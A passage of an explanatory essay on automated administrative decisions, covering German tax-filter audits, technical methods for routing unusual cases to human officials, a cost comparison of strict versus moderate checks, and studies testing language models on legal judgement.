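Some people also use the field when nothing is unusual. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Elektronische Abgabe der Steuererklärung; Verwendung des Freitextfeldes für "Haftungsausschlüsse"* (2019), a letter to the federal chamber of tax advisers, reports that the states' finance authorities had noticed advisers using the field for liability disclaimers. If a firm adds the same disclaimer to 2,000 returns, officials receive all of them, even though the program might have handled them well.

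Most income tax assessments still involve an official. The share issued fully automatically rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to government figures in Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Baden-Württemberg's tax offices completed 4.69 million income tax cases in 2024, 15.93% of them fully automatically (Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025)), so roughly 750,000 assessments were issued without an official reading them first.

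### What the auditors found

The random sample can show what the filter misses only if officials examine the sampled returns properly, which they often failed to do in Rhineland-Palatinate. The auditors checked 488 randomly selected assessments and found deficiencies in 293 (60%). Officials had examined these returns no more thoroughly than the others, and had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five. Even when the figures looked doubtful, they skipped checks as simple as verifying the distance between home and work. The resulting assessments were too low by a net total of more than €175,000.

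The state's tax office replied that officials had handled most of these cases before receiving training on the purpose of the sample, and that the results had since improved. But Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz noted that auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had made similar findings.

Poor checking of the sample also makes the filter harder to improve. The national working groups that adjust its rules rely mostly on results from the sample. If an official approves a sampled return without examining it, the return will appear in the statistics as one that the filter correctly let through. The legal scholar Markus Heinzten argues that the constitutional principles of lawful and uniform taxation create a duty to evaluate these systems, and an evaluation based on unexamined returns hardly fulfils that duty.

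The tax office had also failed to record the taxpayer's information correctly in almost 40% of the cases that the auditors examined. Sometimes the same item appeared under different codes in successive years, which made comparison impossible. The filter could then treat an ordinary return as new or miss a real change.

Tax offices also forecast which taxpayers will need attention. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) describes how they assign each case to one of three risk classes using what they already know about it, partly to make full automation easier. Bavaria's auditors found this model so flawed that they advised against using it until someone had shown it was worth the cost. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) reports that by June 2025 they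 considered their concerns about the system largely met. The finance ministry had rejected special quality teams for the random sample in favour of training and approved a comparison of two of the risk classes.

Other audits found that the filter could also create needless work. Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Einkommensteuerliche Behandlung von Unterhaltsleistungen gemäß § 33a Abs. 1 EStG* (2023), on maintenance payments to relatives, concluded that the filter judged the tax at stake too imprecisely and so gave officials more to check than necessary. Extra checks are a problem because officials do not always complete the necessary ones. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2024 Beitrag Nr. 13* (2024) reports that auditors examined in 2023 how eight tax offices handled three lists of entries that officials had to review, and found the follow-up insufficient. Some of the tax could become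 impossible to collect if the time limit for assessing it ran out before officials followed up.

This does not mean that officials would do better without the filter. It can check at most seven rental properties per return, so officials must check any others unaided. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in those cases and took this as a sign that the screening basically works.

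Outsiders can barely check the filter, because the Fiscal Code prohibits publishing its details where this could endanger lawful and uniform taxation. If people knew that the filter ignored changes below 20%, some would presumably adjust their figures by 19%. This is a fair reason for secrecy in tax, but the secrecy conflicts with the Italian condition that people must be able to understand an algorithm's logic. The reason is much weaker for a check that looks for hardship, because an applicant gains little from being referred to an official unless officials are more generous than the program.

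### Three technical methods

An exclusion rule sends certain kinds of case to an official. The city might exclude everyone who heats with wood from automated decisions, because wood use isn't metered. Much of the German filter seems to work this way. Officials can read and correct an exclusion rule, but it covers only the kinds of case somebody has thought of. After Jonas complains, the city can add a rule for bills below €300, which will help the next person who turns off the heating but comes too late to prevent his refusal.

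Another method compares an application with past ones and stops it if it differs too much. Suppose past bills average €1,200, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of €400. A bill of €6,000 is then (6,000 − 1,200) / 400 = 12 standard deviations above the average. The comparison can also cover combinations, such as a family of five in a flat of 25 square metres, which is unusual even though the family size and the flat size are each ordinary. The advantage over exclusion rules is that nobody has to predict how a case will be unusual.

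However, this method measures how rare an application is, and a rare application does not necessarily require judgement. The €6,000 bill may be a typing error. Jonas's bill is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the city will not stop his application if it sets the limit at three. If it lowers the limit to two, it will stop his application, but also those of people who spent the winter abroad.

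The third method applies to machine learning models that estimate how likely their answer is to be correct. The model abstains if its confidence is too low, and an official decides. The right threshold depends on two costs. Let *c* be the cost of sending a case to an official, *C* the harm from a wrong decision and *p* the model's confidence. Letting the model decide has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the model should abstain if this exceeds *c*, which is the case when

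$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{C}$$

If an official's time costs €15 and a wrong refusal does €600 of harm, the model should decide only if it is at least 97.5% confident. If a mistake does €15,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

The formula works only if the confidence is accurate. A model trained on the city's old decisions may be 99% confident about refusing Jonas because the city has always refused people with low bills. The model may predict very well what the city used to do, but that does not show that the refusal is right. Models can also be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, so it makes sense to combine abstention with a check for unfamiliar cases.

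*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested language models on rewritten consumer complaints and showed that a model's answer can change with the style of writing. As a further check, a city could therefore give the model several wordings of the same application and call in an official if the answers differ. This would not catch cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

No combination of these methods can find a difference that is missing from the data. Suppose Jonas's neighbour Paul has the same income, household size, floor area and bill, but his bill is low because he spent the winter at his daughter's. Their entries are identical, so a program with fixed rules must stop both applications or neither. Somebody has to obtain another fact to tell them apart. The city could ask an open question on the form, phone some applicants with low bills, or announce its refusals in advance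 and wait for objections.

### A check on 40,000 applications

Even when the data contain a clue that a case is atypical, a check that catches more atypical cases usually stops more typical ones too. Suppose the city receives 40,000 applications, of which 800 (2%) are atypical, and can choose between a moderate check and a strict one.

| | Moderate check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical applications that reach an official | 720 (90%) | 792 (99%) |
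| Atypical applications that the program decides | 80 | 8 |
| Typical applications sent to an official needlessly | 1,960 (5%) | 7,840 (20%) |
| All applications that officials must handle | 2,680 | 8,632 |

The strict check finds 72 more atypical applications than the moderate check but sends officials 5,952 more files to review, about 83 for each additional find. At 20 minutes a file, that is 1,984 hours, more than a full-time official works in a year. If each review costs €15, the strict check is worth the money only if a missed case does more than about €1,240 of harm. The moderate check may well be the better choice for a €300 heating grant, but the strict check is cheap compared with the harm of wrongly allowing an old forest to be felled.

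The comparison also depends on how carefully officials read the files. About ten in eleven of the applications that the strict check sends them are routine, which makes it easy to stop looking carefully. The Polish and American studies of overruled recommendations found very different levels of attention. If the larger workload leads officials to overlook one in eight of the 792 atypical cases, they find 693, which is fewer than the 720 that attentive officials would find with the moderate check.

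The city also has to find out how many atypical cases its check misses. It cannot count them directly, because a missed case looks like a routine one. With the moderate check, the program decides 37,320 applications alone. A random sample of 2%, the share that German tax offices use, contains about 746 of these applications and on average only 1.6 of the 80 missed cases. The sample has a one in five chance of containing none. A city that finds no mistakes in its sample therefore cannot conclude that its check catches 99% of atypical cases.

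A 20% sample would contain 16 missed cases on average, but officials would have to read nearly 7,500 files, more than the strict check would add. The city would do better to read a larger share of refusals than of approvals, because a mistaken refusal hurts the applicant most. For logging permits, the sample should probably include a larger share of approvals.

### Tests of language models on legal judgement

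A language model could make an open question much more useful. Officials could hardly read 40,000 answers about heating, but a model could read them all and pass on those that mention something the rules do not cover. To do this well, it has to recognise why an unexpected fact matters. If the city also wants it to decide the case, it has to weigh that fact against others. Researchers have mostly tested how well models weigh facts, and mostly on the work of judges.

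In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which gave four versions of the case. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy, which had influenced the judges, did not.

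A Washington Post column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says this result may show either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. In discretionary decisions, whether an applicant's suffering should count depends on the law. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant in the war crimes appeal, so GPT-4o was correct to ignore it. In a decision about hardship, the applicant's suffering may be the main consideration. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4o would take suffering into account when the law requires it.

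Posner and Saran later tested GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*, which Lawtee summarises in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* In the test case, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in an accident. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a more open standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the comparison did so 52% of the time.

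This study is more relevant to discretion than the first because its open standard leaves more to judgement. But the researchers could mark answers as right or wrong only because the law still led to a particular result under that standard. When an authority has discretion, several outcomes are usually lawful. A perfect score is good evidence that a model can apply difficult law, but weaker evidence that it can identify when to depart from a guideline.

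Criminal sentencing comes closer, because judges usually choose a sentence from a range. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared several models with human judges, using the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

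This is a strong result for consistency, but the benchmark could penalise a judge who notices something unusual. Suppose four judges sentence a man to 12 months, and a fifth gives him 2 because she sees that he acted under threat. The average is 10 months. A model that answers 12 is 2 months from the average, while the judges are 3.2 months from it on average. The model therefore scores better than the judges, even if the fifth judge was right. In ordinary cases, where judges differ for no good reason, the average is a much better guide.

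The newer models in *JusticeAxis* also did well at avoiding both rigid and ungrounded judgements. This result and the sentencing study make it hard to argue that software cannot weigh a case at all. Posner is still cautious about replacing judges, and Posner and Saran (2025) argue in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgement instead of reproducing it. Their argument rests partly on the value of human judgement in itself, so better test results would not necessarily change their minds.

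The experiments on appeals, accidents and sentencing did not test administrative discretion. Participants decided each case from a prepared file. An official who handles heating grants also has to decide whether the file is complete, and may write to the applicant or visit the flat. A more useful test for the city would give models and officials the same 200 applications and include an unusual circumstance in 20 of them. Some applicants would describe the circumstance clearly, and others would only hint at it. The researchers would count how often each participant decided, asked for more information or passed the case on.

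Jonas might write only that it had been a hard winter. A careful official would ask him why his bill was so low. A model could probably do the same if the city let it ask questions, but it would have to guess if it could only answer "grant" or "refuse".
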